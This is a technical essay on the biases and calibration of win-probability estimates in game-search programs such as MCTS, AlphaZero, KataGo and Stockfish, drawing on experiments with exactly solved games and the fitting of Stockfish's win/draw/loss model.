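In MCTS, a position's value is an average over everything the search tried from there, including moves it later rejected. If one move is worth 0.7 and another 0.3, and the search gave them 80 and 20 visits, the average is $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.62$. The player to move can get 0.7 by choosing the better move, so the average is 0.08 too low.

At the opponent's positions, averaging has the opposite effect and makes our estimated win probability too high. If the opponent can choose between replies that leave us with win probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, best play leaves us with 0.3, but 80 visits to the first reply and 20 to the second give an average of 0.38. A search tree alternates between the two players, so averaging can make the final estimate too high or too low.

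The bias shrinks as the search concentrates on the best move. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) shows that AlphaZero's visit counts approximately optimize a trade-off between favouring high-valued moves and staying close to the network's original move probabilities. The weight on staying close falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$ over $N$ simulations. By the paper's formula, if the network gives the two moves above equal probability and the search has split 100 visits 80 to 20, it will have split them about 97 to 3 by 10,000 visits, raising the average from 0.62 to 0.69.

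An average is also slow to reflect a new finding. Suppose a move has averaged 0.80 over 900 visits when the search finds a reply that lowers the move's value to 0.20. After another 100 visits, all of them to that reply, the average is still 0.74. A program that runs out of time at this point overstates its chances by 54 percentage points, although its tree already contains the refutation.

Minimax search, the traditional method in chess engines, gives each position the value of its best move, which is the maximum at our positions and the minimum at the opponent's. This is correct when the values are exact, but when they are noisy the maximum is biased upwards, because a move is more likely to have the highest estimate if its error is positive. If two moves are both worth 0.5 and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 0.1, the higher estimate averages 0.556.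 The minimum at the opponent's positions is biased downwards in the same way.

Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits neural networks, which can represent complicated judgements but may also make spurious errors. Averaging over a large subtree tends to cancel these errors, they say, whereas minimax carries the largest ones up to the root. They offer this as a possible explanation of AlphaZero's strength but don't test it separately. AlphaZero beat the chess engine Stockfish while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, but the two programs also evaluated positions differently, so we can't tell from the match how much the backup rule contributed.

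*Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, by Kocsis and Szepesvári, provides some earlier evidence. It introduced UCT, the version of MCTS whose selection formula appeared in the first section, and compared several methods on 200 random game trees, with 200 runs on each. Sampling moves uniformly and averaging the results kept leading to the wrong move in a significant share of runs, because bad moves never lost their weight in the average. Uniform sampling with a minimax backup would eventually have found the right move, but it made more mistakes than averaging within the searches they ran. UCT, which averages but visits better moves more often, converged on the right move.

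The cancellation argument needs errors that differ from one position to the next. If each of $k$ evaluations has an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation of the average error is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}}.$$

For $\sigma = 0.10$ and 1,000 evaluations, the standard deviation of the average is about 0.003 if the errors are independent. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, it is about 0.07, and adding any number of evaluations would barely lower it.

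Positions in one subtree have most of their pieces or stones in common, so the network is likely to make similar errors on them. If a Go network wrongly treats a large group of stones as safe, it will probably make the same mistake in almost every position the search reaches while the group is still on the board. If each of those values is 20 points too high, their average will be too. AlphaGo Zero rotated or reflected the board at random before each evaluation, which helps when the network misjudges a shape in only some orientations, but not when it misjudges the shape in all of them.

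### What the convergence proofs guarantee

The reputation of MCTS for finding the right answer if it runs long enough was originally based on a theorem by Kocsis and Szepesvári. The theorem covers a single decision-maker in a problem with a fixed number of steps and rewards between 0 and 1. If the search scales its exploration bonus in proportion to the depth of the problem, the expected error of its estimate after $n$ simulations is of order $\ln n / n$, and the chance of choosing a wrong action approaches zero as $n$ grows. Their paper omits most of the proofs for lack of space.

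The proof has a gap. UCT treats each position as a bandit problem, a gambler's choice among slot machines with unknown payouts. Its exploration bonus comes from an inequality for independent payouts that always follow the same distribution. Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, pointed out that payouts in a tree don't meet either condition, because the result below a move depends on choices the search is still revising. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, traced the gap to a lemma that requires independence, which the search lacks. They repaired the result by replacing the original bonus, $\sqrt{\ln t / s}$, with a larger one proportional to $t^{1/4}/s^{1/2}$, where $t$ is the number of visits to the position and $s$ the number of visits to the move.

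Their theorem bounds the expected error of the search's estimate $\hat{V}_n$ by two terms:

$$\left|\mathbb{E}[\hat{V}_n(s)] - V^*(s)\right| \le \gamma^H \varepsilon_0 + O(n^{-1/2}).$$

Here $V^*$ is the value under optimal play, $H$ is the depth of the tree, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the value function's largest error in any position. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is below 1, makes rewards count for less the later they arrive.

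More simulations shrink only the second term. The first depends on the value function and shrinks only as the tree deepens, and does so slowly. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and a depth of 20, it is still 82% of the value function's largest error. Win probabilities are not discounted, because a late win counts as much as an early one, and this fraction approaches 1 as $\gamma$ does. For a planner that reports win probabilities, this kind of guarantee therefore allows the root estimate to be as wrong as the value function's worst estimate, unless the search reaches the end of the game.

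Of the three quantities called "win probability", the limit $V^*$ is the one for perfect play. A search that converged on it would report 0% or 100% in Go. In chess it could also report 50%, the converted value of a draw. Any of these figures could be the correct game-theoretic result and still be badly miscalibrated against an opponent who makes mistakes.

The theorem by Shah and colleagues assumes that each action has only one possible effect. They justify this assumption by saying that most research on game search concerns deterministic games, but it means the theorem does not cover wargames with random combat results. According to the literature review in *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), Cömer and colleagues extended the analysis to random effects in 2025.

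Other methods also have guarantees, but they can require a lot of computation. *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation* (2024) describes an older relative of UCT whose running time doesn't depend on the number of states but grows as $(|A|N)^H$, for $|A|$ actions, $N$ samples at each step and $H$ steps. With ten actions, 100 samples and five steps, that is $10^{15}$.

None of these results guarantees a good answer within a realistic time. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, study a chain of decisions designed to mislead the search. At each step the program can stop or continue. With 25 steps, the reward for stopping is 0.96 at the first step, 0.92 at the second, and so on down to 0 at the last, but a program that never stops gets 1. Early simulations therefore make continuing look worse. Orseau and Munos prove that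 UCT with a larger bonus of this general kind needs more than $10^{100}$ simulations to reach the final reward, whereas checking every sequence of moves takes about 34 million steps. On a 20-step chain, AlphaZero's selection rule needs more than $10^{200}$ simulations if the network gives no guidance on which move to prefer.

The example is a worst case, and a network that favoured continuing would help a great deal. The error in the value is also small, since a search that settles on stopping immediately would return about 0.96 when the true value is 1. But Orseau and Munos show that convergence can take longer than any computer will ever run, so using a convergent method is not evidence that a program's current estimate is close to the true value.

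### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, show that a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect its value to fall short of that estimate, even when each option's estimate is right on average.

The proof takes three steps. Let $\mu_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $V_i$ an unbiased estimate of it. The program chooses the option $i^*$ with the highest estimate, and option $j$ is truly the best. First, $V_{i^*}$ is at least as high as $V_j$, because $i^*$ has the highest estimate. Second, $V_j$ averages $\mu_j$, because it is unbiased. Third, no option is truly worth more than $\mu_j$. Together,

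$$\mathbb{E}[V_{i^*}] \ge \mathbb{E}[V_j] = \mu_j \ge \mathbb{E}[\mu_{i^*}],$$

so on average the winning estimate is at least as high as the true value of the option it belongs to.

Picking the plan with the highest estimate can greatly overstate its chance of success. Suppose ten plans each have a true success probability of 0.60, and the planner's estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest of the ten estimates averages about 0.75. With a hundred plans it averages about 0.85, so the wider search raises the average overstatement from about 0.15 to about 0.25.

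The effect is smaller when one option is clearly best, since luck then matters less to the choice. For three options, with errors of one standard deviation, Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, give these values for the expected disappointment:

| Gap between successive true values (in standard deviations) | Expected disappointment (in standard deviations) | Chance of choosing the best option |
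|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Because of a simulation error, the original paper reported a disappointment of only 0.22 at a gap of 1. The corrected figures show that the curse is still considerable when the planner picks the right option about three times in four.

Unbiased estimates can produce overconfident recommendations because an unbiased estimate isn't necessarily calibrated. Estimates are unbiased if, among plans with a true value of 0.60, they average 0.60. They are calibrated if, among plans with an *estimate* of 0.75, the true values average 0.75. The estimates in the example above are unbiased, but they aren't calibrated because every plan with an estimate of 0.75 has a true value of 0.60. If the planner's estimates were calibrated and the plans were unrelated to each other, choosing the plan with the highest estimate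 would not make the recommendation overconfident.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to turn unbiased estimates into calibrated ones with Bayesian methods. If the true values of plans vary around a mean $m$ with variance $\tau^2$, and the estimation errors have variance $\sigma^2$, the adjusted estimate is

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(V - m).$$

When all the plans are equally good, $\tau = 0$ and the adjustment moves every estimate to 0.60. Suppose instead that the plans' true values vary around 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the same as that of the errors. The best of ten estimates then averages 0.82, and the adjustment halves its distance from the mean to give 0.71, which is also the average true value of the chosen plan. Selection therefore gains 0.11 over the average plan, half the 0.22 implied by the raw estimate.

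The planner can estimate $m$ and $\tau$ from the whole set of options with a hierarchical Bayesian analysis. If ten estimates vary no more than their errors alone would make them, there is little sign that the plans differ. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post named after Smith and Winkler's paper, notes that a second paper took the same hierarchical approach a year after theirs and was cited three times in 20 years.

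Reinforcement learning researchers call the same effect overestimation. Q-learning, a standard method for learning the values of actions from experience, updates each value towards the reward received plus the highest estimated value among the actions available next. Taking the maximum favours estimates that are too high. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) shows that overestimation can arise whatever the source of the errors, and reports that it was substantial in some of the Atari games used to test a well-known deep-learning version of Q-learning. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) explains that overestimation also spreads, because once the value of one state is too high, updates to the states that lead to it inherit the excess. AlphaZero's network avoids this loop because it learns from the final results of games rather than from its own highest estimates.

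Double Q-learning reduces the bias by using one set of estimates to choose an action and another to value it. A planner can do the same by choosing a plan with one batch of simulations and estimating its win probability with a fresh batch. In the ten-plan example, the fresh estimate would average 0.60 if the errors came from random variation in the first batch, but the second batch would repeat any errors that came from the simulator itself.

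### Sampling error and model error

The error in a simulated probability has two parts:

$$\hat{p} - p_{\text{real}} = (\hat{p} - p_{\text{sim}}) + (p_{\text{sim}} - p_{\text{real}}),$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the success rate in the simulations that were run, $p_{\text{sim}}$ is the rate that endless simulations would give, and $p_{\text{real}}$ is the rate in the world. The first part is sampling error. If a plan succeeds in 90% of 10,000 independent simulations, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/10{,}000} = 0.003$, and a 95% interval runs from 89.4% to 90.6%.

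That interval applies only to $p_{\text{sim}}$. Suppose the simulator assumes that the enemy has no reserve nearby, when in fact there is a 20% chance of one. The plan succeeds 90% of the time without a reserve and 30% of the time against one, so its real chance is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78$. A million simulations would narrow the interval to about 90% plus or minus 0.06 points, but the estimate would still be 12 points too high. The analyst can learn about this error only by changing the simulator's assumptions or comparing its forecasts with real results.

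With a fast simulator, sampling error is often a smaller problem than model error. In the ten-plan example, sampling alone would produce errors with a standard deviation of 0.10 only if the planner ran about 24 simulations per plan. At 10,000 per plan, the standard error is 0.005, and the optimiser's curse from sampling adds less than one percentage point to the chosen plan's estimate. If the estimates still miss by ten points, the cause is the model, and the search will favour the plans the model overestimates.

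The standard error also assumes independent trials. Visits in a tree search are not independent, for the reason Coquelin and Munos gave, so putting 10,000 visits into the formula doesn't give a reliable interval. When a network evaluates the positions, repeated evaluations of the same position produce the same value, so they show no sampling error, however large the model error is.

### False independence

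Planners often estimate a plan's chance of success from the chances of its parts, and a common model error is to misjudge how those parts are related. If a plan needs five stages to succeed, each with probability 0.9, its chance is $0.9^5 = 0.59$ when the stages are independent and 0.9 when they are fully correlated, so that all succeed or all fail together. Assuming independence when the stages tend to succeed or fail together therefore underestimates the plan's chance of success.

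The error reverses when any one success is enough, because treating positively correlated attempts as independent then overestimates the chance of success. If three thrusts each have a 0.6 chance of breaking through, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.4^3 = 0.94$ if they are independent, but only 0.6 if they are fully correlated, since whatever stops the first also stops the others.

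Most real cases lie in between, because the parts share conditions such as weather, supply or the quality of the enemy's troops. In the middle column below, conditions are good only part of the time, but each part's overall chance is unchanged. For the five stages, conditions are good in 80% of cases, and each stage's chance is 0.98 in good conditions and 0.58 in bad ones. For the thrusts, good and bad conditions are equally likely, and each thrust's chance is 0.9 in good conditions and 0.3 in bad ones.

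| Plan | Independent | Shared conditions | Fully correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five stages must succeed, 0.9 each | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Any one of three thrusts must succeed, 0.6 each | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.60 |

A simulator treats engagements as more independent than they are when it draws each result separately from a fixed probability. The true probability is uncertain, and an error in the estimate would affect every engagement. This effect has been measured in a cricket model that treats linked events as independent. A value function trained on whole games is less prone to the error because it learns from final results, which already reflect the links between events.

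Wrongly assuming independence can also change which plan the planner picks. For example, the alternative to the three thrusts might be a single concentrated attack with a true chance of success of 0.85, which the simulator estimates correctly. The three thrusts have a chance of 0.83 under shared conditions, so the single attack is slightly better. But a simulator that assumes independence estimates 0.94 for the thrusts, so the planner recommends them.

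## Experiments where the true value is known

A game record shows who won, but not how likely the win was, so analysts usually have to pool many positions to check a program's estimates. If they know the true value of every position, they can check each estimate on its own.

Researchers have two ways to get true values. An exact solver can find the result of perfect play in small games and in some endgames of large ones. For an artificial game of chance, researchers can compute the win probability itself. But AlphaZero's values are trained to predict the results of self-play rather than perfect play, so an estimate can differ from the solver's result and still be calibrated for self-play.

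### Rollouts in constructed Go positions

In an early test of this kind, described in *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go*, Huang and Müller built 15 positions on a 9×9 board in which White has two groups of stones that a competent player would easily keep alive. White wins all 15 with correct play, so Black's correct win probability is 0. They gave the positions to the leading Go programs of 2012 and 2013, which evaluated positions with rollouts, and raised the search from 1,000 rollouts to 128,000. Seven of the programs could report a win rate.

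Huang and Müller report that most of the estimates were between 0.3 and 0.5. Some must have been higher, because they also report that most programs failed more than half the positions even when any estimate up to 0.5 counted as a pass. Estimates from Fuego, which had won a computer Go tournament in 2010, stayed above 0.3 in every position, even with 128,000 rollouts.

The cause was bad moves in the rollouts, which sometimes kill a group that is really safe. If each group survives 60% of the rollouts, both survive in only $0.6 \times 0.6 = 36\%$ of them, so Black appears to win the other 64%. Black's estimate is still 0.4 when each group survives about 77% of the time. When Huang and Müller made one of the two groups unconditionally safe, the search could often resolve the remaining fight, but with two fights the tree was too shallow and the result depended on the rollouts. The program Zen,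 whose rollouts contained a lot of Go knowledge, did by far the best and solved most of the positions.

In a real game in 2010, Fuego's win rate had likewise stayed close to 50% for thirty moves after its professional opponent considered the game over. This supports dfan's remark that weak rollouts pull win rates towards 50%. But the 15 positions can't show how often the problem arose in ordinary play, because Huang and Müller designed them to expose it and tuned their difficulty to Fuego.

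### Learned values in solved games

AlphaZero replaces the bad rollouts with a learned value function, but that function has to generalise to positions that training seldom reached. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues measured how well it does so in Tic-Tac-Toe, where they could compare the network's value with the exact result in every legal position (*Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, 2023).

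After 500,000 training games, AlphaZero with search played optimally, but many of its value estimates were still wrong. Grupen and colleagues measured error as the squared difference between the network's value and the exact value. Both values are on a scale from −1 to 1, so the largest possible error is 4. An error above 1 can occur only if the network gives the losing side the better chance of winning. They found one cluster of errors just above 1 and another above 3.5. In a won position, an error above 3.5 corresponds to an estimated win probability below 7%. Based on their figures, about 4% of all legal positions had an error above 3.

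The largest errors were in positions that training had rarely or never visited. AlphaZero's average generalisation error there was 1.44, which is worse than always predicting a draw, since that would give an error of at most 1.

Grupen and colleagues also trained a version that began each game from a random legal position, so that it visited every position many times. It made almost no errors above 3. This is good evidence that the ordinary program's errors came from limited coverage of positions in training, as the theory of the training loss would suggest, rather than from a network too small to represent the right values. But random starts don't scale to larger games.

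A program can play perfectly despite inaccurate values because its search can still find the right move. Its network has two outputs, a value and a policy, which is a set of probabilities for the next move. Grupen and colleagues found many positions where the policy favoured a winning move while the value predicted a loss, which they call policy-value misalignment. The loss function scores the two outputs separately and has no term for disagreement between them.

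To measure the misalignment, they turn the values into a second set of move probabilities and compare it with the set from the search:

$$D = \sum_a \pi_p(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi_p(a)}{\pi_v(a)}, \qquad \pi_v(a) = \frac{e^{v(s_a)}}{\sum_b e^{v(s_b)}}.$$

Here $\pi_p(a)$ is the search's probability for move $a$, and $v(s_a)$ is the network's value for the position after that move. $D$ is zero if the two sets agree.

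Under this measure, even perfect values leave some misalignment, because values between −1 and 1 cannot produce very sharp probabilities. With one winning move and three losing ones, perfect values give the winning move a probability of 71%. A search that always chose that move would have a misalignment of 0.34, although both its values and its choice of move would be correct. This may partly explain why the version with random starts, whose values were accurate, scored as more misaligned than ordinary AlphaZero.

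The proposed remedy, VISA-VIS, makes two changes to training. First, the program sometimes chooses its move from the values alone instead of from the search. Bad values then lead to bad moves, and the results of those games correct the values. Second, for each position in the training data, the program evaluates the rotated, reflected and colour-swapped versions and adds the one whose value differs most from the original's. With both changes, the share of Tic-Tac-Toe positions with an error above 3 fell to 0.6%. The table gives the other results.

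| Game and measure | AlphaZero | VISA-VIS |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-Tac-Toe, generalisation error | 1.44 | 0.64 |
| 4×4 Tic-Tac-Toe, value error in selected positions | 2.63 | 1.20 |
| 4×4 Tic-Tac-Toe, misalignment in selected positions | 1.41 | 0.33 |
| Connect Four, value error in selected positions | 2.36 | 1.29 |
| Connect Four, misalignment in selected positions | 0.98 | 0.43 |

Grupen and colleagues could not evaluate every position in the two larger games, so they had a trained AlphaZero play 100,000 games against itself, choosing the moves it rated lowest, and kept only the endgame positions where its value estimate was off by more than 1. This left 10,241 positions in 4×4 Tic-Tac-Toe and 52,768 in Connect Four. Because these positions were selected for large errors, the errors reported for them are not typical.

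Choosing the test positions this way also favors VISA-VIS, because any other program should do better than AlphaZero on positions picked for AlphaZero's mistakes. This is less of a concern in 4×4 Tic-Tac-Toe, where three separately trained AlphaZero programs all misjudged the positions. VISA-VIS still leaves a lot of error. Only won or lost positions can have an error above 1, so answering "draw" would give an error of exactly 1 on every selected position, which is lower than VISA-VIS's error in either game.

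### Correct moves and correct probabilities

Several other studies with exact solutions score a program's moves instead of its value estimates. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compares a standard AlphaZero with a perfect solver for Connect Four. In 60 self-play games, the program chose one of the solver's best moves 1,700 times out of 2,165, or 78.5%. In positions reached by random legal moves, it did so in 33 of 56, or 58.9%. Every self-play game contained at least one mistake, and the first came at about the second move on average.

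The drop from 78.5% to 58.9% is consistent with the program doing worse in unfamiliar positions. But with 56 positions, the 95% interval for the lower figure runs from about 46% to 71%, and the random positions may have been harder. The solver also ranks wins by speed, so a move that wins more slowly appears to count as a miss. The program trained on only 14,000 self-play games, compared with 7.5 million for the Connect Four program that Grupen and colleagues used.

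Both percentages measure move choice rather than the accuracy of probabilities, so they don't show whether the estimates are calibrated. A system can choose good moves with inaccurate probabilities, and it can still choose wrongly between two moves of similar value when its estimates are nearly perfect.

In 814 positions from the study's self-play games, the player to move would lose if both sides played perfectly. That player still won in 117 of them (14.4%) because the opponent later made a mistake. If a network were calibrated for self-play, its win probabilities in these positions would average about 14%, and comparing them with the solver's results would make them wrongly look like overestimates. A solver can therefore be used to identify a value that is confidently wrong, such as a 5% chance in a won position, but not to check whether a moderate estimate accurately predicts the program's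 own results.

Kong and colleagues also added the solver's best moves to the training signal. In Connect Four, this raised the match rate to 84.9% in self-play and 76.8% in the random positions. The gap was wider in Chomp, a game in which players take turns removing squares from a grid and the one who takes the poisoned corner loses. In 60 games on a 10×11 board, all 793 of the improved program's scored moves were correct, but these covered only positions that its own play led to. It found a correct move in only 29 of 35 random positions.

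A program with much more training makes far fewer wrong moves. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero, against endgame tablebases, which list the result of perfect play for every position with a small number of pieces. They counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the result. With 400 simulations per move, a strong network made no mistakes in three-piece endgames. In the hardest four-piece group, where each side has a king and a pawn, it made 423 mistakes in 4.7 million positions, about one in 11,000. Without search, the same network made 20,884 mistakes.

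The value output could still be badly wrong. In one position, Leela gave 0.91 to a move that only draws and 0.85 to a move that wins. A value of 0.91 usually converts to an expected score of 96%, but the correct score for a draw is 50%. The search preferred the drawing move until it had run about 12,000 simulations. Haque and colleagues also found that the network without search made more mistakes on positions with rare solution lengths. This again suggests that rarity causes the mistakes, but they counted how often each kind of position occurred in the tablebase, not in the training data.

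### KataGo against an exact endgame solver

Go has no endgame tablebases (Husna, *Analyzing KataGo*, 2024). Exact solutions exist only for special positions, such as endgames in which safe stones divide the board into separate regions. A solver can analyse each region alone and combine the results. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) uses such a solver to test KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which extends AlphaZero's method.

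One experiment tested KataGo on 22 endgame problems from a book on the mathematics of Go. In each problem, White is to play and can win by half a point. With a strong network and a search of 100 visits, KataGo found a winning move in 73.6% of them. It found one in 98.3% of another 126 positions, reached by playing some of the problems out perfectly, but these get easier as the game goes on and often have several winning moves.

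More search did not reliably help. As Husna and Müller raised the limit to 102,400 visits, the strong network's success rate first rose and then fell. In matches against the solver that began from the 126 positions, KataGo kept the win 90.8% of the time. (The paper says these matches used 500 visits per move, while Husna's thesis lists 100.)

In one problem, only one move wins, so its win rate should approach 100%, but KataGo kept every move below 40% through more than 200,000 visits. After about 25,600 visits, it spent almost all of its search on a losing move. In another problem, KataGo found a winning move after 1,600 visits but later switched to a losing one. It gave high win rates to both winning and losing moves and could not distinguish between them. A long search did not correct the errors in either problem.

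Husna and Müller trace many of the mistakes to long corridors of territory with similar values. The network has not learned which corridor is worth slightly more, and choosing the wrong one is enough to lose a game decided by half a point.

These two cases were chosen because the mistakes were interesting, and the paper leaves a systematic measurement of win-rate errors to future work. Neither case shows whether KataGo is calibrated for its own play. A rating below 40% in a won position might be a fair forecast if KataGo is about to play a losing move. Testing this would require having KataGo play both sides from such positions many times and counting the wins.

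### A football game with exact probabilities

Perfect play gives only wins, losses and draws. To test estimates of probabilities in between, Brill, Yurko and Wyner (*Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability*, 2025) invented a much simpler version of American football whose true win probability they could compute.

The ball starts in the middle of the field, two steps from each goal line. On each play, it moves one step left or right with equal probability. If it reaches a goal line, one team scores a point and the ball returns to the middle. After 56 plays, the team that is ahead wins, and a coin flip decides a tie.

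The win probability depends on the play number $t$, the ball's position $x$ and the score difference $s$. At the end of the game it is 1 for a team that is ahead, ½ for a tie and 0 for a team that is behind. Before that, it is the average of the two states that the next play can lead to:

$$W(t,x,s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,W(\text{state after a move left}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,W(\text{state after a move right}).$$

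Suppose the score is tied with one play left, and the ball is one step from the line where our side scores. Half the time our side scores and wins. Otherwise a coin flip decides the game. The win probability is therefore $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. Working backwards from the last play in this way gives the exact value of every state.

Brill and colleagues then simulated 4,101 games, to match a real dataset of 16 football seasons, and fitted a win-probability model to them with XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. As in real data, every play was labeled with the final result of its game. They repeated this with 100 simulated datasets and compared the model's estimates with the exact values.

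To find out how much the shared results cost, they also fitted the model to plays that each came from a different game. The 4,101 full games contain about 230,000 plays, but they produced a model only as accurate as one fitted to about 128,000 independent plays. The effective sample size was therefore 56% of the nominal one. (By the formulas they print, their error measure counts the variance of the estimates twice, so ordinary mean squared error would give a somewhat different percentage.)

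Each game of 56 plays was worth about 31 independent plays, much better than the worst case of one, because plays that share a winner still come from different states of the game. Brill and colleagues found that using every play gave a far better model than keeping one play per game. The effective sample size, as a share of the nominal one, fell to 31% with half as many games and rose to 84% with twice as many.

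The model's error bars did worse. Brill and colleagues computed them with the bootstrap, which refits the model to many resampled copies of the data and takes the middle 90% of the estimates as an interval. This interval should contain the true win probability 90% of the time.

| What the bootstrap resamples | Intervals that contain the true value | Average width (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
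| Single plays | 60% | 2.7 |
| Whole games | 71% | 3.6 |
| Whole games, then plays within each game | 76% | 4.2 |
| The same, but with only 35% as many games | 90% | 6.3 |

Treating the plays as independent made the intervals less than half as wide as needed. Resampling whole games, which can also be used for calibration scores, helped but did not solve the problem. Brill and colleagues attribute this to the bootstrap reusing the same games, so that its resampled sets differ from each other less than new sets of games would.

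An interval 6.3 points wide might run from about 72% to 78%, too wide to separate two options that differ by a couple of points. Even these intervals contained the true probability only about 85% of the time when it was near 30% or 70%. Brill and colleagues could find the right setting, 35%, only because they knew the true values. For real football they suggest choosing the setting with a realistic simulator, but one person they know needed eight months to build one.

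Real football should be harder, as Brill and colleagues expect, because the same number of games has to cover vastly more states. The invented game has three ball positions, two equal teams and three variables, all of which are in the model. A real model must also account for the down, the yards to go, the remaining timeouts and the strength of the teams. If it leaves out something that affects the result, every resampled copy of the data leaves it out too, so the bootstrap cannot reveal the error. They did not simulate a more complex game, so their results don't show how much wider the intervals for real football should be.

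### From small games to large ones

A failure in a tiny game is informative because it is hard to attribute to the game's complexity. Tic-Tac-Toe has fewer than 6,000 legal positions, yet after 500,000 training games AlphaZero still made confident errors in the ones it seldom visited. A Go program can visit only a minute fraction of the game's positions, so it very probably misjudges some of them too, and researchers have searched for such positions by attacking Go programs.

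The 4% of Tic-Tac-Toe positions with very large errors is a share of all legal positions, including many that no sensible player would reach, so the share in actual games should be lower. Grupen and colleagues used small networks and at most 50 simulations per move. A large network trained on more varied games might generalise better, but the larger number of unfamiliar positions in larger games might outweigh that, and experiments on solved games can't determine which effect is stronger.

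Exact solutions for chess and Go also cover only the late stages of a game, when few pieces or few open regions remain. The random-walk model had its largest errors early in the game, because big leads are rare then and the end is still far away. If engines follow the same pattern, their worst estimates may be for early positions that no solver can check.

AlphaZero, Leela and KataGo all searched with the exact rules of their games, and the football model learned from the same process that generated its test data. So none of these experiments measures the error that comes from a wrong simulator, like the one that left out the enemy's reserve.

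## Chess and Go engines checked against played games

When no exact solution is available, developers check an engine's probabilities against the results of played games. Chess has much better records for this than Go, mainly because the developers of the chess engine Stockfish test every change over thousands of games.

### How Stockfish turns a score into probabilities

Stockfish's search gives each position an internal score $v$, which is not a probability. A separate statistical model converts it:

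$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{(a-v)/b}}, \qquad P(\text{loss}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{(a+v)/b}},$$

and the rest is the chance of a draw. Here $a$ is the score at which Stockfish wins half its games against itself, and $b$ controls how fast the chance of winning rises around that point. Both depend on the material left on the board, counted with the traditional piece values (1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook, 9 for a queen). The count starts at 78. If $m$ is the count divided by 58, the latest parameters are

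$$a = -142.7m^3 + 372.4m^2 - 340.7m + 415.2,$$
$$b = 5.9m^3 + 15.6m^2 - 30.6m + 69.6.$$

They come from a developers' note of 1 September 2026 on Next Chess Move's page *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026). The site tests new versions of Stockfish.

The scale's reference point is a material count of 58, which the players reach by exchanging queens and a pair of pawns. At that count, $a = 304$ and $b = 61$, and the engine displays $v/304$. A displayed score of +1.00 therefore means a 50% chance of winning and almost a 50% chance of a draw. At 0.00, each side has a 0.7% chance of winning under the model, and the chance of a draw is 98.7%. According to the Stockfish FAQ, these probabilities are for games against an equally strong opponent, with about a minute per side plus 0.6 seconds per move.

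The same internal score corresponds to a lower chance of winning as pieces leave the board. With these parameters, $v = 304$ gives a 57% chance of winning with all pieces on the board, but only 35% at a material count of 17. The first version of the model, in 2020, used the length of the game instead of material. The developers explained in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200701-0533* (2020) that a one-pawn advantage is more likely to win in the early middlegame than in a late endgame.

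Stockfish's *WDL model*, the guide to an earlier version of the fitting software, describes the procedure. The developers collect games from Fishtest, where they test changes to the engine. They count how often each combination of score, material and result occurs, and fit $a$ and $b$ to the counts. The September fit used 109 million positions from 2.05 million games, so on average 53 positions share each game's result.

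Eight parameters can hardly overfit two million games. But a model this simple gives the same probabilities to every position with the same score and material. In a fortress, for example, the defender has less material but the attacker can't break through. If the search doesn't recognise the fortress, the model treats it like any other position with that score. *Dev Builds » 20210628-1913* (Next Chess Move, 2021) reports that the developers found the fit "quite good" after refitting the model on 10 million games. Neither this source nor the September note gives a calibration error for games left out of the fit, or for particular kinds of position.

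### What the test games leave out

Top engines draw almost every game they start from a balanced position, which makes it hard to tell a better version from a worse one. The developers therefore start their test games from openings that favour one side. In the September data, only 50% of the positions came from drawn games. It isn't possible to tell from these data whether a given score leads to the same results in games from balanced openings.

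According to Next Chess Move's *Tweak and update the WDL model*, an earlier refit used only games between almost equally strong versions of the engine, running on a single processor thread. It also dropped positions with a material count below 17, because including them made the fit less accurate for fuller boards. The resulting model describes evenly matched engines at one speed. A contributor to the forum thread *Stockfish has included WDL stats in engine output* pointed out that any such probability depends on which features of a position the model uses and which games it is based on.

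Fishtest can also end games early. In a 2020 exchange in *Stockfish has included WDL stats in engine output*, kinderchocolate and Alayan discussed the problem that Fishtest recorded a win once the score had stayed at four pawns for a few moves, although some of those games would have ended in a draw. The engines' own scores then decide the recorded result, and every game stopped at this score counts as a win in the data used to fit the model. This makes the fitted chances of winning too high near the cutoff. The effect may be small, since strong engines rarely fail to win with such an advantage, but measuring it would require playing those games to the end.

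### Why the fit has to be repeated

Stockfish's internal scores have no fixed unit. When the developers train a new evaluation network, the scores may grow or shrink even if the engine's play doesn't change. In January 2024, they reported that scores had drifted upwards after a change to the networks, and they raised the reference value of $a$ from 328 to 345 (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20240121-1145*, 2024).

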